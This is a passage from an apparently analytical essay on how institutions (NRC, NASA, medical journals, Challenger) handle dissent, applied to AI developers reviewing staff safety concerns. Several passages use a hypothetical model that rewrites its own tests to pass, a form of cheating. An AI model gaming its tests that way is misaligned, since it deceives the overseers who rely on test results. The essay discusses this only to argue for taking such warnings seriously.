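There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for how often a DPO changes the NRC's position. In 2000 the inspector general's auditors found that the agency didn't even have an accurate list of its DPOs. More than forty years after the programme began, Harrison (2018) recommended in an internal NRC report, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, that the agency track which cases "made a positive difference". In the comparison Harrison used, NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration's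 drug centre didn't measure how well their dissent processes worked either, except through surveys.

A tally of DPO decisions would miss some useful findings and could record unfinished cases as successes. In one case the auditors examined, a panel rejected the filer's technical claim but found flaws in the agency's process. The office director agreed to fix them, but the division director responsible ignored the instruction. Another DPO had been closed for six years without anyone settling how to carry out the resolution.

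Even an accurate rate would be hard to interpret. If 2 of 24 DPOs changed the agency's position, the panels might be biased, or most of the objections might be wrong. To find out which, someone would have to check, perhaps years later, whether a sample of the rejected objections were correct.

The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the programme even if it never changed a decision, because the agency values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a reasonable basis for having a dissent channel, but a company that relies on one to identify dangerous models also needs to know whether it works for that purpose.

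Harrison also collected more than 400 complaints about the two channels. People who had filed objections mostly worried about whether the process was effective, while the managers who decided cases mostly worried about how much time it took. If a company lets only its managers redesign the process, they will probably prioritize speed over effectiveness.

### What happened to the people who filed

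The most quoted figures come from a survey of people who had filed non-concurrences. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. A quarter thought managers had passed them over for promotion, and a quarter reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said that managers had fully considered their views before deciding.

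These numbers are alarming, but the article doesn't give the number of respondents. The first four percentages are possible with as few as eight people, but the 32% isn't, so the number of respondents may have varied by question. If the 75% means six people out of eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%, and that range is valid only if the people who answered were typical of those who didn't.

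The data on DPO filers are even more limited. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists obtained an internal NRC study of reprisals with the survey results blacked out, then compared it with a leaked copy. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he points out that answers of 11% and 22% in the 2013 survey suggest nine respondents. In 2016, every answer was 0% or 100%, which could mean a single person. The NRC withheld the figures because the group was so small that readers might work out who had said what.

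The NRC had already published a much more positive account of what was probably the same 2013 survey. It had contacted the 12 DPO filers who still worked at the agency, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views, seven said it had fully considered them, and six had received awards. The two accounts are compatible, since one or two people can suffer for filing while most of the other filers are satisfied.

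Seven of the nine DPO filers felt their views were fully considered, compared with 32% of non-concurrence filers. This might mean that an independent panel helps, but nine people are very weak evidence, and the survey excluded anyone who had left the agency. The auditors in 2000 had met a former employee who blamed his departure on the hostility he faced after filing a DPO. If dissenters who are treated badly tend to leave, a survey of those who stay will overstate how well dissenters are treated.

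Performance records are a partial check on what people remember. In 2010, the inspector general found that several employees received lower ratings in the period just after they filed a non-concurrence, but couldn't establish that the filing was the cause. To do that, the auditors would have needed to compare filers with similar colleagues who hadn't filed, because every year some people's ratings fall for other reasons.

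Formal complaints of reprisal are rare. The study released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) found about five in three years. It also found that the NRC kept no central record of them, and suggested that employees might not report reprisals because they expected disbelief, inaction or further retaliation. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a company treats its dissenters well.

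Bad experiences don't deter everyone. Of the 27 users the auditors interviewed in 2000, only nine believed the agency had directly addressed their issue, but 18 said they would use the programme again, some because they thought the issue was important enough.

### What everyone else expects

For every person who files a DPO, hundreds of colleagues only hear about it. Staff-wide surveys sample far more people and show what those colleagues expect.

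| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 25% thought the climate for using the DPO process was favourable, and 40% didn't |
| 1998 | 45% believed it was safe to speak up at the NRC |
| 2015 | 77% believed it was safe to speak up, and about 62% would be willing to use one of the two channels |
| 2017 | 69% believed they could raise concerns without negative consequences |

The questions differ, so only the 1998 and 2015 figures on speaking up are directly comparable. They show a big improvement, although the NRC notes no significant change on that question since 2009. In 2015, about 15% of staff were unwilling to use either channel, and 82% of these (roughly one in eight of all staff) gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. About a third believed that using the channels would harm their career, and around half didn't know.

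The inspector general's next survey, in February 2020, had 2,132 participants out of about 2,802 employees. Scores had fallen since 2015 in all 12 comparable categories, significantly in nine (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2020). The category for differing-views processes was among those that fell least. The survey took place six years before the NRC shortened its deadlines, so it can't show how staff have responded to that reform.

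The survey also found that senior and middle managers scored the agency at least ten points above its average in nearly every category. Employees without supervisory duties scored it below average in all of them, and significantly below average on differing views. A manager who asks other managers whether people feel free to speak will therefore get an overly positive answer.

Doubts about the process, as well as fear, keep people from filing. Harrison found that people's reluctance seemed to depend on how negative they expected the experience to be, and that a main contributor was their belief that the process didn't work. Better protection against retaliation would do little to encourage employees who expect a polite hearing but no change.

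### NASA's dissent path

NASA has tried to reduce the pressure on dissenters by changing who controls their budgets. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, it set up an independent technical authority made up of engineers, safety specialists and medical staff whose funding and chain of command are separate from those of the projects they oversee. A project manager who is behind schedule therefore can't cut their budget for objecting. If a decision puts people at risk, the technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the project manager must formally accept the risk.

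NASA also has a formal dissent procedure for anyone on a project. People who disagree with a decision can accept it anyway, support it while noting their disagreement, or file a dissent. If they file one, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. The next level of management then decides, and the dissenter can keep appealing up to NASA's administrator. Writing down the agreed facts is useful because it shows whether the two sides disagree about the evidence or only about how much risk to accept. NASA accepts anonymous dissents and has an ombudsman, according to the comparison in Harrison.

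This system was tested publicly in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but didn't appeal, partly because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't show that they were wrong about the risk. Their independence ensured that Griffin knew exactly what they thought when he accepted the risk, but they couldn't veto the launch.

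### The hotline study

The best large-scale data on internal reporting come from corporate hotlines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 American companies, using records from a firm that runs such hotlines. An increase of one standard deviation in employees' use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

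Companies with busy hotlines may face fewer lawsuits because managers learn of problems early and fix them before anyone sues. But the correlation could also arise because well-run companies both encourage employees to report problems and treat workers and customers better, in which case they would face fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. Companies were not randomly assigned to have busy hotlines, and although Stubben and Welch adjusted for the differences they could measure, trust in management is hard to measure.

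The finding counts against treating a quiet hotline as a good sign. Similarly, Harrison reports broad agreement among people at the NRC that the number of dissent filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, and so doesn't measure whether the process works.

Perhaps little else carries over to technical dissent. Most hotline reports are about conduct, such as harassment, theft or false expenses, and an investigator only has to find out whether somebody broke a rule. Settling the engineer's claim that a model cheats may take new experiments and people who can interpret them. Hotlines also receive enough reports for statistics to be useful, while the NRC gets a handful of formal dissents a year. Lawsuits are a poor measure of success for an AI developer, because a dangerous model used only internally may not lead to any until it causes a disaster.

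An AI developer should have people outside the decision maker's chain of command examine each formal dissent, and should tell staff what changed as a result. The developer should also recheck a sample of the dissents it rejected and survey both current and former employees to find out whether the channel works.

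## Rejection because a claim seems implausible or its author lacks standing

An employee who speaks up still has to get past the first reader, who may be a team lead with ten minutes to spare. Ten minutes is rarely enough to find out whether a claim is correct, so the reader judges whether it sounds like the sort of thing that could be. People tend to reject correct claims at this point for one of three reasons:

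- Nobody can explain how it would happen ("Why would the model rewrite its own tests?").
- It conflicts with an accepted theory ("Models of this size can't do that").
- The person making it is junior, an outsider or hard to get along with.

Readers often mix these reasons without noticing, although some are much better than others. Two famous medical cases involve all three.

### Childbed fever in Vienna

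In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the First Clinic and midwives in the Second, and which clinic a woman entered depended mostly on the day she arrived. Between 1841 and 1846 about 9.9% of the women in the First Clinic died, against 3.9% in the Second. Most of these deaths were from an infection called childbed fever.

In March 1847 a pathologist at the hospital died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. His body showed much the same damage as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the First Clinic, concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the autopsy room to the women they examined. That would also explain why fewer women died in the care of midwives, who did no autopsies. In mid-May he had the clinic's doctors and students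 start washing their hands in a chlorine solution.

These are the First Clinic's monthly death rates for 1847:

| Months | Death rates | What the staff were doing |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 3.2%, 1.9%, 3.6% | No chlorine, but few autopsies |
| April and May | 18.3%, 12.2% | Many autopsies, with chlorine only from mid-May |
| June to August | 2.2%, 1.2%, 1.9% | Chlorine washing |
| September to November | 4.6%, 4.0%, 4.5% | Chlorine washing, with some careless students and two patients with infectious discharges |
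| December | 2.9% | Chlorine washing |

Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the death rates from Semmelweis's records and found an average of 2.0% from June 1847 to February 1849. In 1848, the only full calendar year of handwashing, both clinics had a death rate of 1.3%.

Semmelweis's colleagues had to judge a much weaker case. In late 1847 his supporter Ferdinand von Hebra published results that covered only the first seven months of chlorine handwashing. Maternal mortality averaged 3.0% in those months, compared with 2.9% from January to March, before the handwashing began. Johann Klein, who ran the clinic, attributed the improvement to natural variation. This was reasonable at the time, since the monthly rate had ranged from under 1% to over 22% in 1841 alone.

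Semmelweis could answer Klein because another doctor had held his post that winter, and that doctor and his students rarely did autopsies. Semmelweis returned on 20 March and dissected corpses nearly every morning before examining patients. In April, 57 of 312 women died. The low death rate that winter therefore supported his theory, but readers could see this only if they knew who had been doing autopsies.

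Other colleagues objected on theoretical grounds. Professor Levy of Copenhagen argued that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails couldn't kill anyone. Nobody in 1847 could explain how it might, because bacteriologists didn't show that microbes cause disease until decades later. Most doctors on the Continent blamed bad air, usually along with other causes such as fear or wounded modesty, whereas Semmelweis insisted on a single cause for every case.

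Semmelweis was also accusing his readers. If he was right, doctors had killed thousands of women and midwives were safer. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) gives this as one of the main explanations for the hostility. It compares Semmelweis with the surgeon Joseph Lister, who won colleagues over fairly quickly with an antiseptic spray. Lister's method targeted the air above the wound, so it fitted the old theory and didn't blame the surgeon's hands. But Lister also published after Louis Pasteur had made germs a respectable explanation, so the comparison can't show how much the accusation mattered.

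Semmelweis made things worse for himself. Several colleagues reported some of his results in 1848. The full figures for that year were far better than those Hebra had announced, but Semmelweis didn't publish them until 1861. By his own account, he expected time to "break a path for the truth". His book was long and self-promoting, and it put down some of his critics. Lynøe and colleagues also found a misprint in his figures (912 births in February 1847 instead of 312), which makes the death rate before washing look like 5.6% instead of 7.8%. They think it strengthened Klein's doubts, but the misprint is in a table from years later, so the first critics may never have seen it.

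The rejection of Semmelweis's claims was never total. A favourable notice in a medical journal, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever* (1852), called his evidence "overwhelming", and many clinicians adopted the handwashing while rejecting the theory. That was sensible, because the precaution was inexpensive and had good results even though the explanation was doubtful. Semmelweis might have persuaded more people if he had presented the handwashing as effective for unknown reasons. A faculty commission could also have examined his results in 1848, but Klein protested and the ministry intervened before it could begin.

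### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

Barry Marshall was a trainee in Perth, Australia, when he began working in 1981 with the pathologist Robin Warren, who had noticed spiral bacteria in stomach samples. About thirty attempts to grow the bacteria failed because laboratory staff threw the plates away after two days. In April 1982 they left one in the incubator over the long Easter weekend, and colonies appeared. By October Marshall had results from a study of 100 patients, and all 13 with ulcers of the duodenum (the first part of the intestine) carried the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

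In January 1983 Marshall sent the Australian Gastroenterology Society a report suggesting that the bacterium might cause ulcers. The society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its meeting but rejected his. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that Martin Blaser, who later became a leading researcher on the bacterium, heard Marshall speak that year and thought, "This guy is a madman."

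Most doctors believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive in for long. Nobody knew then that *H. pylori* makes an enzyme that produces ammonia, which neutralises the acid around the bacterium. Gastroenterologists also had a good theory that excess acid caused ulcers. According to Science-Based Medicine's *H pylori plausibility and Greek tragedy*, acid treatments healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment, which the acid theory didn't explain very well.

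A specialist in 1983 could also say that researchers had already tried the bacterial theory of ulcers and it had failed. Early in the twentieth century, researchers blamed ulcers on at least two other bacteria, and nobody could replicate their results. One of these researchers, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in places such as the mouth, and advised surgeons to remove the infected parts. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) found that researchers had largely abandoned the theory even before 1954, when a study of 1,180 people, using a stain unsuited to detecting spiral bacteria, reported no bacteria in the stomach lining.

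Marshall was new to the field and brash. According to Good Morning America, Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, recalled that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called his opponents the "Acid Mafia". But his manner had no bearing on the findings from the 13 patients. Sceptics could test the result by looking for the bacterium in their own patients, and several did.

Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria himself. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but it cleared up without causing an ulcer. In 1985 and 1986, he and his colleagues randomly assigned 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers to different combinations of drugs. Ulcers healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and 61% of those who still did. Within a year, ulcers returned in 21% of the patients who were free of the bacteria and 84% of those who weren't. Patients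 weren't randomised by whether their bacteria survived, but such a large difference is hard to explain unless the bacteria were causing ulcers to return.

Marshall's team published the trial in 1988, and other groups reported similar results between 1987 and 1990. In 1994 a consensus panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. A few critics still objected that nobody had produced an ulcer by infecting an animal or a person, although by then doctors could cure most of these ulcers by killing the bacteria.

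### Is the suppression a legend?

Eleven years passed between the rejection of Marshall's abstract and the NIH statement, and researchers spent roughly the first seven of them running trials. These dates don't fit well with the story, often told, that Marshall was a genius whom the establishment suppressed. It would have been a mistake to give antibiotics to millions of patients in 1983 based on a correlation in 100 people.

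Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) makes a similar point about science. The blogger checked the first ten names on a viral list of scientists whose colleagues had supposedly ridiculed them before accepting that they were right, and found that only about a third fit that description. Most had faced doubt only briefly, kept the respect of their field, or belonged to a sizeable minority who agreed with them. Acceptance took perhaps ten years on average. But ten names is a small sample, and the list can't include anyone who was right but never got credit.

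John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, decided in 1958 that ulcers were caused by an infection. He treated patients with a mixture of antibiotics and eventually claimed 30,000 successes. The Greek authorities refused to approve the drug, a medical journal rejected his paper, and a disciplinary committee fined him. In 1967 he proposed a trial at a state hospital, with 50 patients on his drug and 50 on the usual treatment. He wrote that he could understand why the authorities wouldn't approve the drug, but not "their refusal to test it". They refused again, and he died in 1980.

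Science-Based Medicine argues that Lykoudis failed mainly because he never identified a bacterium, and that his patient testimonials and political allies made him look just like a quack from the outside. Both points seem right, and they are good reasons for not approving his drug. They are much weaker reasons for refusing a trial of 100 patients, since a trial is the way to tell an innovator from a quack.

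The legend therefore exaggerates how badly scientists treat correct claims that someone manages to test. Marshall could run his own trials and his critics could repeat them, so the question was settled within about a decade. A decade is still too long for an AI developer with a launch in three weeks. An employee who lacks the model access or computing power to test a warning is also more like Lykoudis than Marshall.

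### What journal editors miss

Medical journals offer a rare chance to measure how well a first reading works, because rejected papers usually appear elsewhere. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* or *The Lancet* (Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* summarises the results). The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. On average, accepted papers received more citations than rejected ones, and rejected papers that editors had sent out for review received more than those turned down on a first reading. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

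The 14 misses sound damning, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The journals accepted 62 of the 819 manuscripts that eventually appeared in print, or 7.6%. If editors had chosen at random, the chance of rejecting all of the top 14 would have been

$$(1 - 0.076)^{14} \approx 0.33$$

The result suggests that editors are bad at spotting outstanding papers, but it doesn't show that they are biased against them. If each of the 14 papers had been three times as likely to be accepted as the average paper, the journals would have rejected all of them only about 3% of the time.

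Citations also measure influence, not correctness, and an editor may reject an excellent paper because it doesn't suit the journal's readers. Other studies are more favourable to editors. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) found that papers accepted by one such journal were later cited more than those it rejected. In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) found that editors were less than half as likely to reject a future high-impact paper as an ordinary one. Paine and Fox counted the top tenth of papers as high-impact, whereas Siler's 14 were roughly the top fiftieth, so editors may be good at recognising very good work and still miss the most unusual.

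A filter can work well on average but fail on unusual cases, because the average depends almost entirely on ordinary ones. Suppose an AI developer receives 200 concerns. Of these, 160 resemble problems the company has seen before, and 48 of those are correct. The other 40 seem strange, and only 2 are correct. A reviewer who forwards only the familiar concerns will catch 48 of the 50 correct ones and raise the share of correct concerns among those the company examines from 25% to 30%. That is a good filter by most measures, but it misses both correct concerns that seemed strange. Those two may well be the most dangerous, since the company probably has tests and safeguards for familiar problems but none for these.

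EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) likewise concludes from Siler's study that methods that raise the average quality of published papers may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. This risk is tolerable for journals because rejected authors can submit elsewhere, as most in Siler's study did. But an employee whose team lead dismisses a concern may have nowhere else to take it.

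A second reader might help a company dismiss fewer valid warnings, but that person should review the warnings the first reader rejected. *Desk Rejection Decisions* (2026) found that the three chief editors of a public health journal disagreed mainly over vague criteria such as "novelty" and "originality" when deciding which manuscripts to reject before review. The journal will now seek a second opinion on manuscripts that an editor is considering for peer review. If the second editor sees only those, the change can stop weak papers but can't rescue good ones that the first editor has already rejected.

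### When implausibility is a fair reason

Reviewers can't be expected to give every strange claim as much attention as a likely one. The problem is distinguishing implausible claims from ones they merely don't understand.

A missing mechanism counts against a claim only to the extent that people would know the mechanism if the claim were true. Let $C$ be the claim and $N$ the fact that nobody can explain how it would work. By Bayes' theorem, $N$ multiplies the odds of $C$ by

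$$\frac{P(N \mid C)}{P(N \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose someone says that a magnet taped to a fuel pipe halves a car's petrol consumption. Engineers understand engines very well, so if this were true, somebody could almost certainly explain it. The probability that nobody can explain it might be 0.05 if the claim is true and nearly 1 if it is false, so the lack of an explanation lowers the odds that it is true about twentyfold. In Vienna in 1847, nobody could have explained how childbed fever spread even if Semmelweis was right. Both probabilities were close to 1, so Levy's point about fingernails should have barely changed the odds.

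A missing explanation is only weak evidence against a concern about an AI model. Researchers can partly trace how a model produces an answer, but they often can't explain a behaviour even after seeing it many times. Suppose an engineer reports four logs in which a model rewrote its tests, and a reviewer gives the concern that the model cheats a 10% chance of being correct. Suppose also that the chance of nobody being able to explain the behaviour yet is 70% if the model does cheat and 95% if it doesn't. The lack of an explanation should then lower the reviewer's estimate to about 8%, which is too small a drop to justify dismissing the concern. The same reasoning applies to concerns that are little more than an impression, like those of the testers who felt that a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o was slightly off but couldn't say why.

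Conflict with existing beliefs is a better reason to doubt a claim, but only if the claim conflicts with observations and not just with the usual explanation of them. The acid theory rested on the observation that reducing acid healed ulcers, which is compatible with a bacterial cause because acid and bacteria could both be involved. Similarly, the security specialist suspects that the model could break into well-defended networks if it had better tools. The evaluation showed only that the model failed with the tools it had, so a colleague would be wrong to cite it as proof that the specialist is mistaken.

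Some concerns do conflict with solid observations. An employee might report that a model is learning from its conversations and repeating one user's secrets to another, although the company hasn't retrained it and it has no memory between sessions. Engineers can check the files that hold the model's weights and confirm that they haven't changed, so a reviewer can fairly give this explanation very little credence. Still, the employee may really have seen one user's text appear in another user's session, perhaps because of a faulty cache, and that would be a serious problem. The reviewer should judge the observation separately from the employee's theory about it, just as some clinicians adopted chlorine washing without believing in cadaverous particles.

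It is also reasonable to doubt a claim because similar claims have failed before, as earlier searches for an ulcer bacterium had, but only if someone tested those claims. Cases that a company closed without examining the claim don't count as failures.

A lab can test a reviewer's scepticism by asking which observation would have to be wrong, or need another explanation, if the concern were correct. Klein could have pointed to the low death rates of the previous winter, and somebody could then have looked up who had been doing autopsies. Levy could only have said that he found the idea hard to believe. A reviewer who gives an answer like Levy's is mostly reporting the limits of their own knowledge.

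Readers use an author's standing as a substitute for evidence when they can't check the claim itself. Whether junior or abrasive people are wrong more often is an empirical question. Relying on standing is most tempting with someone like Lykoudis, who had only his word and his patients' testimonials. When an employee attaches the logs, the reviewer can read them, so it shouldn't matter much whether they came from a senior scientist or a contractor who is rude in meetings.

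Even when a lab fairly judges a concern implausible, that only justifies putting less effort into it. A claim with a 2% chance of being correct may have to wait if it would take a team a month to investigate, but someone should check it if that only takes an afternoon of rereading four logs.

An AI developer shouldn't dismiss a concern because nobody can explain the behaviour or because of who reported it. A reviewer who rejects a concern as implausible should write down which observation it contradicts. A second reader who rechecks rejected concerns should include the ones that seemed strangest.

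## Who has to prove what before a launch

A concern that passes its first review may still be unresolved when a launch is due. Someone then has to decide whether to launch without knowing if the concern is correct. The decision often depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

| Evidence when the decision is due | If the company must show that the model is safe | If the employee must show that the model is unsafe |
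|---|---|---|
| Shows that the model is safe | Launch | Launch |
| Inconclusive | Hold | Launch |
| Shows that the model is unsafe | Hold | Hold |

The two rules differ only in the middle row, but most late concerns probably fall there. If the engineer with four suspicious logs reports them three days before the launch, and a proper test would take two weeks, nobody will know by the launch date whether the model cheats.

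A company can have the first rule in writing and still drift into the second as the launch date approaches. Reviewers have approved the model and the launch will go ahead unless somebody stops it, so people tend to ask for proof from whoever wants to change the plan. They don't ask the reviewers to justify their approval again, although the reviewers gave it before they had heard about the logs. Because of the deadline, the engineer also loses the two weeks in which they could have found the proof.

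(Nobody can prove that a model is completely safe, so in practice the first rule means showing that it meets some agreed standard.)

### The night before Challenger

Two solid-fuel booster rockets, each built in segments, helped launch NASA's space shuttle. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and hot gas that got past both rings could destroy the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama oversaw the work.

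On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that Challenger was due to launch the next morning in freezing weather. They feared the cold would make the O-rings too stiff to seal the joints in time. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the rings were at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas got past the first ring in two joints.

That evening the engineers and managers held a teleconference, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later pieced together from testimony:

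1. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F.
2. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled, but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, argued that the data didn't support the recommendation.
3. Thiokol's staff left the call for five minutes and stayed away for about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they could see that they weren't getting through.
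4. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said that they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided without the engineers.
5. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with the NASA managers there. But nobody told the officials with final authority over the launch about the engineers' objections. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

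Lund told the commission that he was used to defending the boosters' readiness to fly, and that the roles had switched that night without his noticing. His team had tried to prove that the boosters would fail but, he said, "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Boisjoly described the same reversal. Not everyone on the call agreed. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), with Boisjoly as a co-author, note that another Thiokol engineer thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours.

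The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the seals would fail. The boosters had six of these joints and five held, so a general claim that cold seals fail would have been wrong about most of them. Boisjoly could say only that the cold made a failure more likely, and when Marshall's staff asked him to quantify his concern, he didn't have the data.

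### Was the objection reasonable?

Mulloy had some decent arguments against a temperature limit for the joints. The shuttle had flown 24 times without one, and Thiokol was proposing it on the eve of a launch. If NASA adopted it, he said, the next launch might have to wait until April. Thiokol's figure of 53°F was only the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight, and nobody had shown that the seals failed below it. An O-ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, although in a test device and not a real joint. O-rings had also sealed after engineers cut pieces out of them.

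The engineers had test results too. In 1985 Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart, roughly as a joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In flight the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. But full-size boosters had fired successfully on the ground with O-rings at 47°F to 50°F, so Robison and colleagues call the test data "a mixed bag".

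The evidence was mixed, so the decision depended on who had the burden of proof. The best argument for putting it on those who wanted to launch is that NASA had never launched in such cold. Estimates of the launch temperature ran from 26°F to 31°F, more than twenty degrees below any previous launch. McDonald also thought the boosters were qualified only down to 40°F, though Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the propellant, which was warm enough. The earlier approvals were based on warmer launches, so they were weak evidence that this one was safe. For the same reason, tests of a model's safeguards in English are weak evidence that those safeguards will work in a country where few people speak English.

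NASA was willing to delay launches. It had already postponed Challenger several times, most recently on the 27th because of high crosswinds. Nobody had to prove that the wind would wreck the shuttle, because NASA had agreed on a wind limit beforehand. It had no such limit for the temperature of the joints. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known about the engineers' recommendation.

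NASA received a second warning that morning, about the ice that covered much of the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), said it couldn't assure a safe flight. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice wouldn't hit the orbiter, and managers went ahead with the launch. The commission criticised NASA for appearing to make Rockwell prove that launching was unsafe. It also found that ice didn't cause the accident and that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous. A Rockwell vice president later said he had never used the words "no-go".

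### The flights that nobody plotted

The managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. These seven flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, showed no clear pattern. One participant pointed out that gas had got past a ring even at 75°F, which seemed to refute the idea that cold was to blame.

Leaving out the undamaged flights made it impossible to see the effect of temperature. Among damaged flights the damage rate is 100% at every temperature, so they can't reveal whether cold makes damage more likely. The Presidential Commission put the missing flights back:

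| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

$$\binom{7}{4} \Big/ \binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10626} \approx 0.003$$

or about one in 300. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because people picked out temperature as the factor to examine after the accident, but it is still a strong pattern.

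In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated from data on 23 earlier launches that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%, and that waiting until 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. The 13% figure is a big extrapolation, since no earlier flight had been colder than 53°F. The air had warmed to 36°F by liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, so the figure may also be for slightly colder conditions than Challenger's.

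Even if the 13% estimate of the risk is right, the launch would probably have succeeded. Someone who had to prove that the shuttle would fail would have lost the argument, although hardly anyone would knowingly put seven people on a rocket with a one-in-eight chance of being destroyed. A successful flight would also have given NASA an argument for launching in the cold again.

Accounts differ on how much the missing flights affected the decision. In an introduction reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley wrote that the data on the seven damaged flights played an important part in the discussion. The design expert Edward Tufte later blamed Thiokol's engineers, arguing that a single graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. He also found that the 13 charts they prepared gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights. Robison and colleagues reply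 that the engineers had tried to get the other temperatures but didn't have them.

Boisjoly had also inspected the damage himself. After the 53°F flight, the grease between the rings was jet black along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. After the 75°F flight, it was light grey along arcs of 30 to 40 degrees. This answered the objection about the warm flight fairly well, since it suggested that much more gas had got through in the cold. But photographs of grease were less persuasive than numbers, and the engineers didn't have the data to provide the numbers others demanded.

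### Did the managers know?

A common view of the accident is that managers under schedule pressure knowingly risked the crew's lives. The commission came fairly close to saying this. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them.

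The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct, but NASA's archives convinced her that the Challenger launch was a mistake (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). She uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people gradually come to accept departures from a standard because earlier ones did no serious harm.

The boosters' designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. When a ring came back eroded, engineers analysed the damage and judged it an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. The next successful flight made that judgement a precedent. At one stage NASA predicted worst-case erosion of 0.090 inches. It considered this safe because tests had shown that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%.

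Vaughan also found innocent explanations for some of the most damning evidence:

- Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint before each of the last six flights, which looked like ignoring a rule. At NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review.
- Boisjoly had warned of a "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, but this was a standard label for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category.
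- The engineers who opposed the launch had helped write the earlier assessments that called the risk acceptable.
- Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, and the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify.

Boisjoly testified that no engineer in Thiokol's room spoke in favour of launching. Both accounts could be true, since some engineers may have kept quiet and others were in Alabama or Florida.

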